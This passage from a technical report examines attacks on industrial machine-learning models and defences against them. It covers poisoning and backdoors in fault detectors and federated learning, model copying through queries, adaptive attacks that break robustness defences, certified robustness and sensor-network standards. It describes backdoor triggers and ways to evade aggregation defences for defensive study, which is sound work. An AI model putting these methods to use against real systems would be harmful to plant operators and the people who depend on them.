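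Outlier filtering would remove some of the added records, but an attacker can choose ones that look ordinary. Ozbek and colleagues tested this by adding the attack records closest to the average normal state. At low proportions, these records often did less harm than randomly chosen ones, but at 10% they severely degraded several neighbour-based detectors. *Online AutoML* (2026) cites similar work on networked devices, in which poisoned data with plausible values evaded statistical filters.

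### Backdoors

The attacks above make a detector worse overall or unable to detect one kind of sabotage, and a good test might reveal either problem. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a model that finds voltage faults in a simulated power grid. A second neural network learned to make small changes to the grid data, and the fault detector learned to output "no fault" whenever those changes were present. Accuracy on clean data fell only from 0.87 to 0.84, a drop that an operator could easily attribute to chance. They report that the attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned and had a stronger effect with more. Their attacker took part in the training process itself, which is a strong assumption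 for an outsider.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies widely between fields. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, gives a figure of fewer than 300 files for a large language model, a tiny fraction of its training data. The attacker's access to the data also matters. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, criticises one published attack for assuming that the attacker controls every input variable, since in practice those inputs come from many separate sources.

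A tester who knows the trigger can easily check a model for a backdoor, but otherwise has to search for it. If a model reads 17 sensors over 30 time steps, a trigger that changes a single reading could be in any of 510 places. A trigger that changes two readings could be in any of 129,795 pairs of places, and the tester would also have to try different values for each reading.

### Poison in a shared model

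Machines rarely run until they break, so a single plant may have few records of failures. *FedCMAPSS* (Palazzo, 2026) gives this scarcity as a reason for companies to train a shared model through federated learning. In each round, a central server combines the parameter updates that participants send. The server never receives their data, so it can't check whether the data has been corrupted.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) used the NASA turbofan data to simulate four operators with 50 engines each. One operator maliciously altered 30% of its training examples, replacing the last temperature reading at the compressor outlet with an unusually low value and relabelling the engine as healthy.

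The server combined the operators' updates by averaging them. After the attack, the shared model classified 94.9% of engines close to failure as healthy when the low reading was present. Its forecasts on clean data had a typical error of 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without the attack, so an operator who tested only on clean data would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Krum measures the distances between whole updates and uses only the one closest to its nearest neighbours. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) reports a comparable test on industrial IoT data in which 30% of participants were malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in each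 study.

| Rule for combining updates | Mitra and colleagues, 1 attacker in 4 | *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning*, 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.8% | 38.7% |
| Krum | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| FLAME, a newer defence | – | 12.8% |

Krum was the best rule in one study but did worse than the trimmed mean in the other, so a rule's good result in one federation is weak evidence that it will do well in another. The second study's own method had the best result in that study, at 8.7%.

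Krum also gives up much of the benefit of sharing, because it uses one operator's update per round and discards the rest. Without any attack, its typical error was 18.7 cycles, compared with 16.6 for plain averaging. The operators averaged 17.9 when each trained alone, so with Krum they gained no accuracy from working together. Mitra and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by letting each operator keep its own final layers and applying Krum only to the shared part. The backdoor then worked 2.8% of the time, but 14.7% on harder data.

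When two of the four operators reversed and magnified their updates without coordinating the content, the error rose to 84 cycles with both the plain average and the trimmed mean. Krum held it to 24 on average, with large differences between runs. Attackers who work together are a bigger problem. If the two had sent identical updates, Krum would have chosen one of them, because with four participants it scores each update only by its distance to the nearest other update, which would have been zero.

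The mathematical guarantee behind Krum requires at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, which means five for one attacker and seven for two. It therefore doesn't cover a consortium of four plants. Mitra and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack that poisons only a few important layers of a network and got past the trimmed mean, FLAME and a variant of Krum, with a success rate of up to 97%.

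*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) argues that each existing aggregation rule fails under some conditions and proposes a new one that gives less weight to updates far from the median. The new rule stayed accurate against three types of attack with up to 40% of participants malicious. Krum's record suggests waiting to rely on it until other teams have tested it against attackers who know the rule.

### Tampered models and updates

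An attacker who can replace the finished model does not need to poison its training data. Many developers start from a downloaded pre-trained model, and a tampered copy can contain a backdoor. Some common file formats also allow a model file to run code when it is loaded, so a tampered model can act as ordinary malware.

The security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet. These registries store packaged software for other machines to download, and outsiders could write to 70% of them. It also found 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. The count isn't specific to factories, but a gateway that fetches its model from a writable registry would install whatever an intruder had left there.

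Factories have similar weaknesses in the rest of their software. For *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*, Maggi and Pogliani attacked a demonstration factory in Italy that makes toy phones with real industrial equipment. They showed that malicious add-ins for engineering software can compromise a whole system, and that third-party code libraries can compromise custom IIoT devices. They didn't study machine-learning models, but the program that runs a model on a gateway also depends on third-party libraries.

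The main defence is to sign the model file. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the gateway refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops someone from swapping the file in the registry or on the way to the plant. It doesn't help if the intruder has the key or if the developer signs a model that was already poisoned. The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's output, such as the small rescaling file that Boadu and colleagues deploy beside their model.

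An experiment in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning* shows that identity checks do little against bad data. Poisoning reduced the shared model's accuracy from 94.2% to 67.8%. Attestation, which verifies that a device is genuine and runs approved software, raised it only to 68.1%. A device can pass this check and still train on false readings. A rule that judged updates by how the resulting models used their inputs raised accuracy to 91.4%.

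### Copying a model through its answers

Some models are easy to copy. One example is the linear health score from the discussion of false readings, which multiplies 100 inputs by weights and adds up the results. An attacker who can submit any inputs and see the exact score needs 101 queries to copy it. Setting every input to zero reveals any constant in the formula, and setting one input at a time to 1 reveals each weight.

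Hiding the score gives only limited protection. If a vibration monitor outputs only "normal" or "alarm", the attacker can still find its limit by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. For a range of 0 to 10 mm/s, the attacker first tests 5 mm/s, then 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the result. Ten queries narrow the range to about 0.01 mm/s.

Copying neural networks and large random forests takes many more queries, and the copy is usually approximate. An approximate copy may be enough for an attacker, because attacks designed on a substitute model often transfer to the original.

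A query limit caps the number of queries a user may send in a given time. It works best where legitimate users send few. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds handles 2,880 queries a day, so a limit that allows normal operation would also let an attacker copy the linear model in under an hour. Checking the content of queries would help more, because no real machine sends an input of 99 zeros and a 1.

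An attacker can also avoid querying the model by training a substitute on recorded traffic, as Erba and colleagues did, or by stealing the gateway that holds the model file. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) surveys attacks and defences at every stage of building and running models, but measured results for query limits on factory models are hard to find.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes case studies as well as techniques, so it is the natural place to look for real cases. According to MITRE (2026), ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

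Trend Micro contributed a case study about the poisoning of a cloud-hosted model and says the study is based on a real-world attack. Its announcement doesn't identify a victim or mention a factory. The company also noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, too few to show how often attacks happen in any one industry. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk on recent malicious attacks, includes examples of attacks on the computers that host AI systems rather than on the models.

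Intrusions into industrial equipment are much better documented. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a joint warning from the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies about attackers who used AI as a tool to target industrial controllers. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 shops. Kim and colleagues open their survey of industrial AI security with a real case in which spies misused Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations.

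None of these incidents was an attack on a factory's own model, so public evidence of such attacks is weak at best. A plant manager has good reason to deal with exposed controllers and blank passwords first. An intruder who can already stop a motor has little need to manipulate the model that monitors it. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants the damage to look like wear.

That kind of attack would also be the least likely to appear in a database. If a poisoned model missed a failing bearing, the miss would look like an ordinary mistake, and the plant would probably replace the bearing and retrain the model. Even attack records in the training data wouldn't prove sabotage, because missing labels and misaligned time windows can put them there by accident, as Ozbek and colleagues point out. To tell the difference, investigators would need the old model, the exact data that trained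 it and a log of who changed that data. A plant that overwrites all three at each retraining can't determine afterwards whether the model was sabotaged.

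## Why robustness tests do not yet yield a pass mark

A plant may never learn that someone has tampered with its model, so it has good reason to test the model before relying on it. The obvious test is to attack the model and count how often it still gives the right answer. A standard could then set a pass mark. In the invented motor example, the model must detect at least 85% of failing bearings when an attacker alters each reading by up to 5%.

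That pass mark covers every possible alteration within 5%, and a tester can try only some of them. For a model that takes 100 readings, moving each one fully up or fully down already gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A pass mark needs a lower limit on how well a model withstands tampering, but attacks give only an upper limit. If the tester's best attack leaves the model detecting 90% of failing bearings, the true figure is 90% or lower, and a better attack might bring it down to 20%.

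### Defences that passed their authors' tests

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's inventors had argued that it resisted attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the nine worked by making the model's gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy.

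Suppose a defence for a vibration monitor rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 mm/s before passing it to the model. A change of 0.001 mm/s then usually has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The tester wrongly concludes that the model is robust. Because rounding barely changes a reading, an attacker can leave it out when calculating the gradient and restore it when checking the result. Where other defences added randomness, attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

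The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its inventors' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong:

- An attack with many small steps does worse than one with a single large step.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random changes fool the model where calculated ones fail.
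- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

A standard could require testers to check for all of these signs, which would take little work. The checks would expose some faulty tests, but a test with none of the signs could still have missed a stronger attack.

Researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences, although almost all of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

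One of these defences kept only the largest values in each layer of a neural network, which made the output jump erratically when the input changed. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy, so adding the defence had made the model weaker.

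Another defence, a detector, added noise to each image and measured how the classifier's scores changed, on the theory that altered images react differently from genuine ones. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images so that their scores matched those of a genuine image from another class and stayed stable under noise, and the detector caught none. Replayed sensor readings escape factory detectors for a similar reason. NIST cites a later result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't make the problem easier.

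Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. They attributed the failures to how developers had tested them, often reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. No single attack worked on all 13 defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

That conclusion may not last. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents tried to break defences on their own. One agent succeeded on 75% of exercise-style tasks but only 13% of real implementations, and an agent with a stronger model succeeded on 21% of the real ones. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents presumably break more.

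Reliance on the attacker's skill is a problem for certification because two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same model if one employs a more inventive attacker. A standard meant for passing or failing products, such as the draft prEN 18282, needs criteria that give the same result in both laboratories.

### What a benchmark score means in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, runs the same package of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every model so that results are comparable. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 robust models in the leaderboard's four categories with ordinary models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows how much less accurate the robust models are than ordinary models of the same or a related design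 when neither is under attack.

| Test images and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
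| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

In the first category, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. A pass mark of 85% under attack would fail every model in that category, even though the attacker can change each pixel value by only about 3% of its range. A bearing model might do better or worse, and a standards committee would have little basis for choosing a pass mark because no comparable record exists for vibration data.

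Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. The best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and the most robust one misclassifies 6.4%, nearly 13 times as many. If the average accuracy loss of 7.6 points carried over to a factory detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, the detector would give about 219 more wrong answers a day, and operators would probably switch it off.

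AutoAttack is a much better test than most inventors of defenses ran themselves. Its developers used it to re-examine more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. But its results are still only upper limits on robustness. Talluri cites a newer attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models.

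Researchers have also repeated the mistakes of 2018. Several teams proposed cleaning each image with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, before classifying it. Talluri reports that this defence's measured robustness collapsed in 2025, when other researchers calculated the gradient correctly and took enough random draws.

The choice of attack matters as much as its strength. In another benchmark that Talluri reviews, researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A model that resists small changes to every reading may still fail when one reading changes a lot or the whole signal shifts in time, so a standard that tests only one type of attack would overstate its robustness.

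NIST complains that researchers' results routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions and methods. In *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards*, Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025) similarly find that differences in assessment methods often make performance reports inconsistent. Of the 21 standards and drafts they list for systems that analyse images, they class only one, IEEE 2671-2022, as specific to manufacturing, and they classify it as dealing with performance and system design, not security or robustness.

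Even if testers agreed on which attack to use, a plant might not have enough recorded failures to test on. To be 95% confident that a model detects at least 85% of failing bearings, a tester needs records of 19 failures with no misses, or 30 with one miss. A plant that replaces its bearings before they fail may have no such records. Records from other plants or a simulator could fill the gap, but the result would apply to the machines recorded or simulated, not necessarily to the plant's own.

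### A guarantee within a radius

NIST names three families of defence against evasion that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. The last two can provide certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays the same for all input changes within a stated size. This guarantee sets a lower limit on the model's robustness, which testing with attacks can't do.

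Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a random forest. The system makes many copies of a set of readings, adds random noise to each copy and has the model classify them all. Its answer is the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no attacker can change the winning class by moving the original readings a distance of less than R, where:

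R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is drawn from a normal distribution.
- pA is a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class.
- pB is an upper bound on the probability that it assigns a noisy copy to any one other class.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed values lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

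Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which mathematicians call the ℓ₂ norm.

Suppose engineers rescale the motor's readings so that each has a standard deviation of 1, then add noise with σ = 0.25. If the model classifies at least 90% of noisy copies as "failing" and at most 10% as "healthy", then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. The noisy copies form a cloud around the true readings. If the boundary between the two classes is flat and 90% of the cloud lies on one side, the boundary is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32 from the centre. A curved boundary may pass closer to the true readings, but Cohen and colleagues proved that moving the readings by less than R still can't change which class wins the vote, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote.

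With a certified radius of 0.32, the guarantee covers a change spread evenly over 100 readings only if each reading moves by no more than 0.32 ÷ √100 = 0.032 standard deviations. The linear health score from the discussion of false readings failed when an attacker moved each of 100 inputs by 0.1. If those inputs are on the same scale, that attack has a total size of 1.0, about three times the certified radius. An attacker who controls a sensor node isn't limited to changes within the radius. Moving a single reading by 10 standard deviations exceeds the radius about 31 times over, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

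More votes help only slightly. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is wrong. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the largest radius they can certify with σ = 0.25 is about 0.95, still just short of 1.0. More noise would raise the ceiling, but it would also hide the pattern the model is looking for. Their ImageNet results show this cost:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
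|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The radius doesn't grow with the number of readings, so a window of 400 readings would leave only 0.016 for each. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable, which allows a larger σ. The same may hold for a vibration signal sampled more often, because neighbouring samples contain much of the same information.

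Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Factory models can be much faster. The one that Boadu and colleagues ran on a virtual gateway took 0.09 milliseconds per decision. At that speed, processing the 100,000 copies of an input needed for a certificate would take about 9 seconds. That would be fast enough for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, but not for a model that helps control a machine. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies, which would take about 9 milliseconds. Real factory hardware would probably be slower.

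A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that always answers "healthy" gives the same answer however its readings change, and it never detects a failing bearing. Cohen and colleagues therefore count an image as a success only if the answer is both certified and correct. The guarantee also covers only the model that produced the votes. If someone poisoned its training data, the model may give wrong answers that are still certified as stable.

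The guarantee does not keep the system useful under attack either. The smoothed classifier gives no prediction when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately push inputs towards a tie. Plant staff would then have to check the affected machines themselves. Because the theorem applies to classification, engineers would also have to convert a forecast of remaining life into classes such as "more than 30 cycles left" and "30 or fewer".

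### ISO/IEC 24029 and formal verification

ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, is the international standard that deals most directly with these questions. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods and classifies them as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, from 2023, sets out how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of samples. It covers properties such as stability (whether the output stays the same throughout a defined range of inputs) and sensitivity (how far the output can vary within that range).

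For the motor, an engineer could take a recorded bearing failure, allow every reading to vary by up to 5%, and use software to try to prove that the alarm always stays on. If some variation turns the alarm off, an exact method can find a set of readings that does so, which is more useful to the developer than a percentage. The engineer could also exclude impossible inputs, such as violent vibration in a motor that isn't turning.

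The series is a methodology and sets no pass mark. The user decides which range of inputs to examine and how much change in the output to accept. A supplier could follow the method correctly and prove stability for input changes of 0.1%, but that proof would be worthless against someone who controls the sensor. The series' title also limits it to neural networks, which leaves out random forests like the one on Boadu and colleagues' gateway.

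The computation needed for exact verification grows quickly with the size of the network. In many neural networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network behaves like a simple linear formula only while that pattern stays fixed. Fifty neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. Good software rules out most of them without checking each one, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 neuron outputs. Even at that size, developers had to train the network in a way that limited what it could learn.

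Conservative methods save time by calculating a range that is guaranteed to contain each neuron's output. Unless the software has a bug, they never certify an unstable model, but they may fail to certify a stable one. Suppose two neurons both output the same vibration reading, which lies between 2.0 and 2.2 mm/s, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a method that tracks each neuron separately would only place it between −0.2 and 0.2. If the alarm limit is 0.1, the method can't rule out a false alarm.

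NIST still lists poor scalability, heavy computation and support for only some mathematical operations as the main limits of formal verification. These limits matter less for a small vibration model than for a large image classifier, so some factory models may be among the easier ones to verify. However, Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification tools, so a laboratory would have to check the tool before relying on its proofs.

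### How cryptography and functional safety set pass marks

Laboratories routinely apply pass marks in some other fields. To test a product that uses the AES cipher, a laboratory feeds it published inputs and compares the results with published outputs, and the product fails if a single bit is wrong. Passing shows that the product implements the cipher correctly. Confidence in the cipher itself comes from more than 25 years of public attempts to break it, not from a proof.

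Every product that uses AES benefits from outsiders' attempts to break it, because the cipher is the same in all of them. A model that monitors bearings belongs to one plant or supplier, and few outsiders will ever try to break it. AES also needs only its key to stay secret. An attacker who knows everything else about the cipher still has up to 2¹²⁸ keys to try, and the owner can replace a stolen key in minutes. A model has no key, so an attacker who copies the file has everything needed to design an attack.

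Functional safety, the engineering of systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, has numerical targets. Under its main international standard, IEC 61508, a continuously operating safety function at the second of four levels must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. Engineers estimate that rate from the known failure rates of components, and they also follow rules for designing and documenting the system.

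Much of this arithmetic relies on faults occurring by chance. If two independent detectors each miss 1% of failing bearings, both miss the same one in only 0.01% of cases, but an attacker who knows how to fool both can do it every time. Adding another type of sensor may not prevent this. NIST reports that models combining several types of data aren't necessarily more robust, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several types at once.

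Carmakers have worked on combining AI with functional safety for longer than most industries. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, concludes that formal proofs of safety can't be expected yet for systems as complex as those in self-driving cars. It recommends basing the case for safety on data instead, and monitoring the system in use to check that the data it receives still resembles the data used in development.

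They also warn that fine-tuning a model changes its parameters and makes earlier proofs and tests obsolete. A factory that retrains its detector every month would therefore need a new test every month. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device, and NIST warns that this can make the model easier to attack. A laboratory that tested only the full-size version would not have tested the model that runs on the gateway.

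Cost has limited the use of formal methods even in fields where they work. NIST observes that they are very expensive in avionics and cryptography, and that engineers use them mainly where regulations require it. The formal methods in ISO/IEC 24029 may well stay rare in factories too, until a law or a customer requires them.

### The case for imperfect tests

A robustness test can show that a model is insecure even if it can't show that a model is secure. For example, the fixed attack that Arunkumar and colleagues ran on turbofan forecasts misled an undefended model about most healthy engines. That model would have failed any standard that included such an attack, even without agreement on what counts as robust.

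NIST defends testing before deployment on similar grounds. Tests can close off many routes of attack, so that an attack takes more effort than some attackers can or will make. Real attackers also use simpler methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study in which a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by calculating gradients. Fairly basic tests would cover such methods.

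This argument is weaker for factories. Someone who sends fraudulent web pages can try thousands and needs only a few to work, so simple tricks are enough. A saboteur who wants a particular pump to fail, and who may already have spent months getting into the plant's network, has more reason to study the model first.

A fixed list of attacks also encourages suppliers to prepare only for those attacks. Adversarial training nearly stopped Arunkumar and colleagues' fixed attack, but an adaptive one still worked about half the time. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring that testers get full details of the defence and spend a minimum amount of time trying to break it. They would report what they tried and how far they got, which is less convenient for a buyer than a certificate but harder to misread. The list would also need frequent updates. ISO reviews its standards at least every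 five years, but Tramèr and colleagues broke a new generation of defences only two years after Athalye and colleagues had broken the previous one.

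## ISO/IEC 29180 and the security of sensor networks

ISO/IEC 29180, an international standard for sensor network security, covers the first part of the data's path through the plant, from the vibration sensor to the gateway and on to the server. It has hardly changed since 2012, but because it protects messages, it goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks on models.

The standard is a joint text with ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, which approved it in February 2011 as Recommendation X.1311. ISO/IEC's *Security framework for ubiquitous sensor networks* (2012), which has identical text, followed in December 2012. At ISO and IEC, it belongs to SC 6, the subcommittee for telecommunications between computer systems within their joint technical committee, JTC 1. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page document, but ITU-T offers it as a free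 download.

In June 2015, ISO/IEC published a three-page corrigendum to the standard. It probably makes the same change as ITU-T's *Correction of references to withdrawn standards* (2014), in which case it only updates references to other documents. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard on 23 December 2024, so the 2012 edition remains current.

### Sensor nodes, base station and application server

A "ubiquitous sensor network" has three parts. Sensor nodes measure something and send the results, usually by radio. A base station, or gateway, collects their messages and links them to other networks. An application server receives the readings and may also control the nodes. For the motor, these are the vibration sensor on the housing, the gateway on the shop floor, and the historian or cloud store. ISO/IEC also allow the application server to sit inside the gateway, an arrangement similar to Boadu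 and colleagues' gateway, which runs their model.

ISO/IEC wrote the 29180 standard mainly for sensor networks outside factories. Its diagram of uses includes flood and fire monitoring, farming, logistics, military sites and structural health monitoring, but not machine maintenance. ISO/IEC expects many cheap nodes, densely spread over a wide or hostile area and often scattered at random, so each node's neighbours are not known in advance. A factory network is easier to set up securely, because a motor's sensor has a known location and the engineer who fits it can record its identity and load its keys.

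ISO/IEC 29180 describes five communication patterns. In the one that most factory traffic follows, a node sends readings to the base station. In the other four, the base station sends messages to one node, to a group of nodes or to all nodes, or nodes send messages to each other. Messages to all nodes need particular care because they can carry new software, and a forged one could reprogram every sensor in the plant.

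### Attackers with motes and attackers with laptops

ISO/IEC 29180 separates threats to the wireless sensor network from threats to the ordinary Internet Protocol (IP) network between the gateway and the server. It describes security on the IP network as very similar to an older ITU-T architecture, X.805, and so concentrates on the sensor network.

ISO/IEC 29180 describes two types of attacker. A mote-type attacker has equipment about as capable as a sensor node (a "mote"), can reach a few nodes and may jam nearby radio signals. A laptop-type attacker has more powerful equipment and may eavesdrop on the network. Karlof and Wagner drew the same distinction in *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2003), a paper on how attackers divert messages between nodes.

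Some of the threats follow from the hardware, since someone who gets hold of a node can read out its keys and stored measurements. Tamper-resistant nodes would prevent this, but ISO/IEC consider them too expensive for most large networks and accept the cost mainly for military and safety-critical uses. This objection is weaker for a factory, which may need only a few hundred nodes and already spends far more on the machines the nodes monitor.

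Attackers can also exploit a node's limited battery. ISO/IEC warn that a node able to perform public-key cryptography, which is used for digital signatures, may become vulnerable to denial of service. Suppose checking a signature takes 0.05 joules and the node's coin cell holds about 2,400 joules. An attacker who sends ten messages a second with invalid signatures would drain the cell in about 80 minutes, even though the node rejects every message.

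The base station is the most attractive target, because the security of the whole sensor network depends on it. ISO/IEC call it a single point of failure but assume that it has ample computing power and may be part of a trusted computing environment. Karlof and Wagner assume that base stations are trustworthy. That assumption is doubtful for a factory gateway, given that some industrial devices let administrators set a blank password.

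In many wireless networks, nodes also relay each other's messages, which allows attacks on routing. In a sinkhole attack, a malicious node advertises a good route to the gateway so that its neighbours send their traffic through it. It can then forward some messages and drop the rest. In a Sybil attack, one device uses many identities. In a HELLO flood, a powerful transmitter makes distant nodes register it as a neighbour, and they waste messages trying to reach it. A companion standard, ITU-T's *Security requirements for wireless sensor network routing* (2012), specifically covers routing. A plant whose sensors all communicate directly with the gateway avoids most of these attacks.

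### Keys, tags and counters

ISO/IEC 29180 organises its requirements by security dimension, the property that needs protection, and takes its definitions of authentication, confidentiality, integrity and access control from an older standard. It describes nine groups of techniques and sorts the resulting functions into mandatory, recommended and optional. A product that claims to conform must strictly follow every requirement worded "is required to". The table shows how the main techniques apply to the motor.

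| Technique | What it does for the motor | Attack it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Key management and node authentication | The gateway accepts readings only from sensors the plant installed | An outsider's transmitter sends forged readings |
| Encryption with those keys | Only the intended receiver can read the vibration data | Eavesdropping |
| Data freshness | The gateway rejects old messages | An outsider records messages and sends them again |
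| Authenticated broadcast | Sensors obey only the real gateway | A forged command reprograms the sensors |
| Secure data aggregation | Another node checks summaries of several readings | A relay node reports a false average |
| Tamper-resistant module | The keys are hard to extract from a stolen sensor | A thief impersonates the sensor |

Several of these techniques can use a message authentication code, a short tag that the sensor calculates from the message and a secret key:

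tag = MAC(K, node number, counter, reading)

The sensor and the gateway share a key, K. The gateway repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its result differs from the tag it received. An attacker who changes the reading from 4.5 to 2.0 mm/s in transit also needs a matching tag, and without the key can only guess it. Each guess at a 64-bit tag has about a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of being right.

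The counter goes up by one with each message, and the gateway rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This stops an attacker from replaying old messages. However, an attacker can jam the link, record a new message before it reaches the gateway and deliver it an hour later, because its number is still higher than the last one accepted. To detect the delay, the gateway also needs a time stamp in each message, and the sensor needs a reasonably accurate clock.

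Key management determines which nodes share a key. A single key for the whole network is simple, but an attacker who extracts it from one sensor can impersonate all the others. ISO/IEC 29180 also defines pair-wise keys, each of which protects the link between two nodes. In a network of 1,000 nodes, a node that shares a separate 16-byte key with each of the others must store 999 keys, or about 16 KB. ISO/IEC considered that very difficult with the memory available at the time. A factory sensor that communicates only with its gateway needs one such key, and a gateway for 200 sensors needs 200.

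Broadcasts are harder to protect. If all sensors hold the key that authenticates the gateway's commands, anyone who extracts it from one sensor can forge a command to the rest. Digital signatures would solve this, but they require the public-key calculations that ISO/IEC wanted to spare small nodes. A common workaround is for the gateway to tag a command with a key that only it knows and reveal the key a few seconds later. The sensors act on the command only if it arrived before the gateway revealed the key. To verify the key, they check that a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, turns it into the previous key.

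Data aggregation combines readings inside the network to save transmissions. ISO/IEC define secure aggregation as aggregation that keeps the result intact even if a small number of malicious aggregation nodes try to influence it. In the scheme they outline, the network elects an aggregation node and a supervisor. The supervisor uploads its own message, which helps determine how far to trust the aggregation node. A revocation message can then exclude a dishonest aggregation node.

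Secure aggregation protects the calculation but not the readings that go into it. Suppose four bearings vibrate at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 6.0 mm/s, so the true average is 3.0. If the aggregation node reports 2.0 to hide the failing bearing, a supervisor that received the same four readings can detect the false average. But if the fourth sensor itself reports 2.0, the aggregation node and the supervisor both calculate 2.0, and the false reading goes undetected.

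### An authentic reading can still be false

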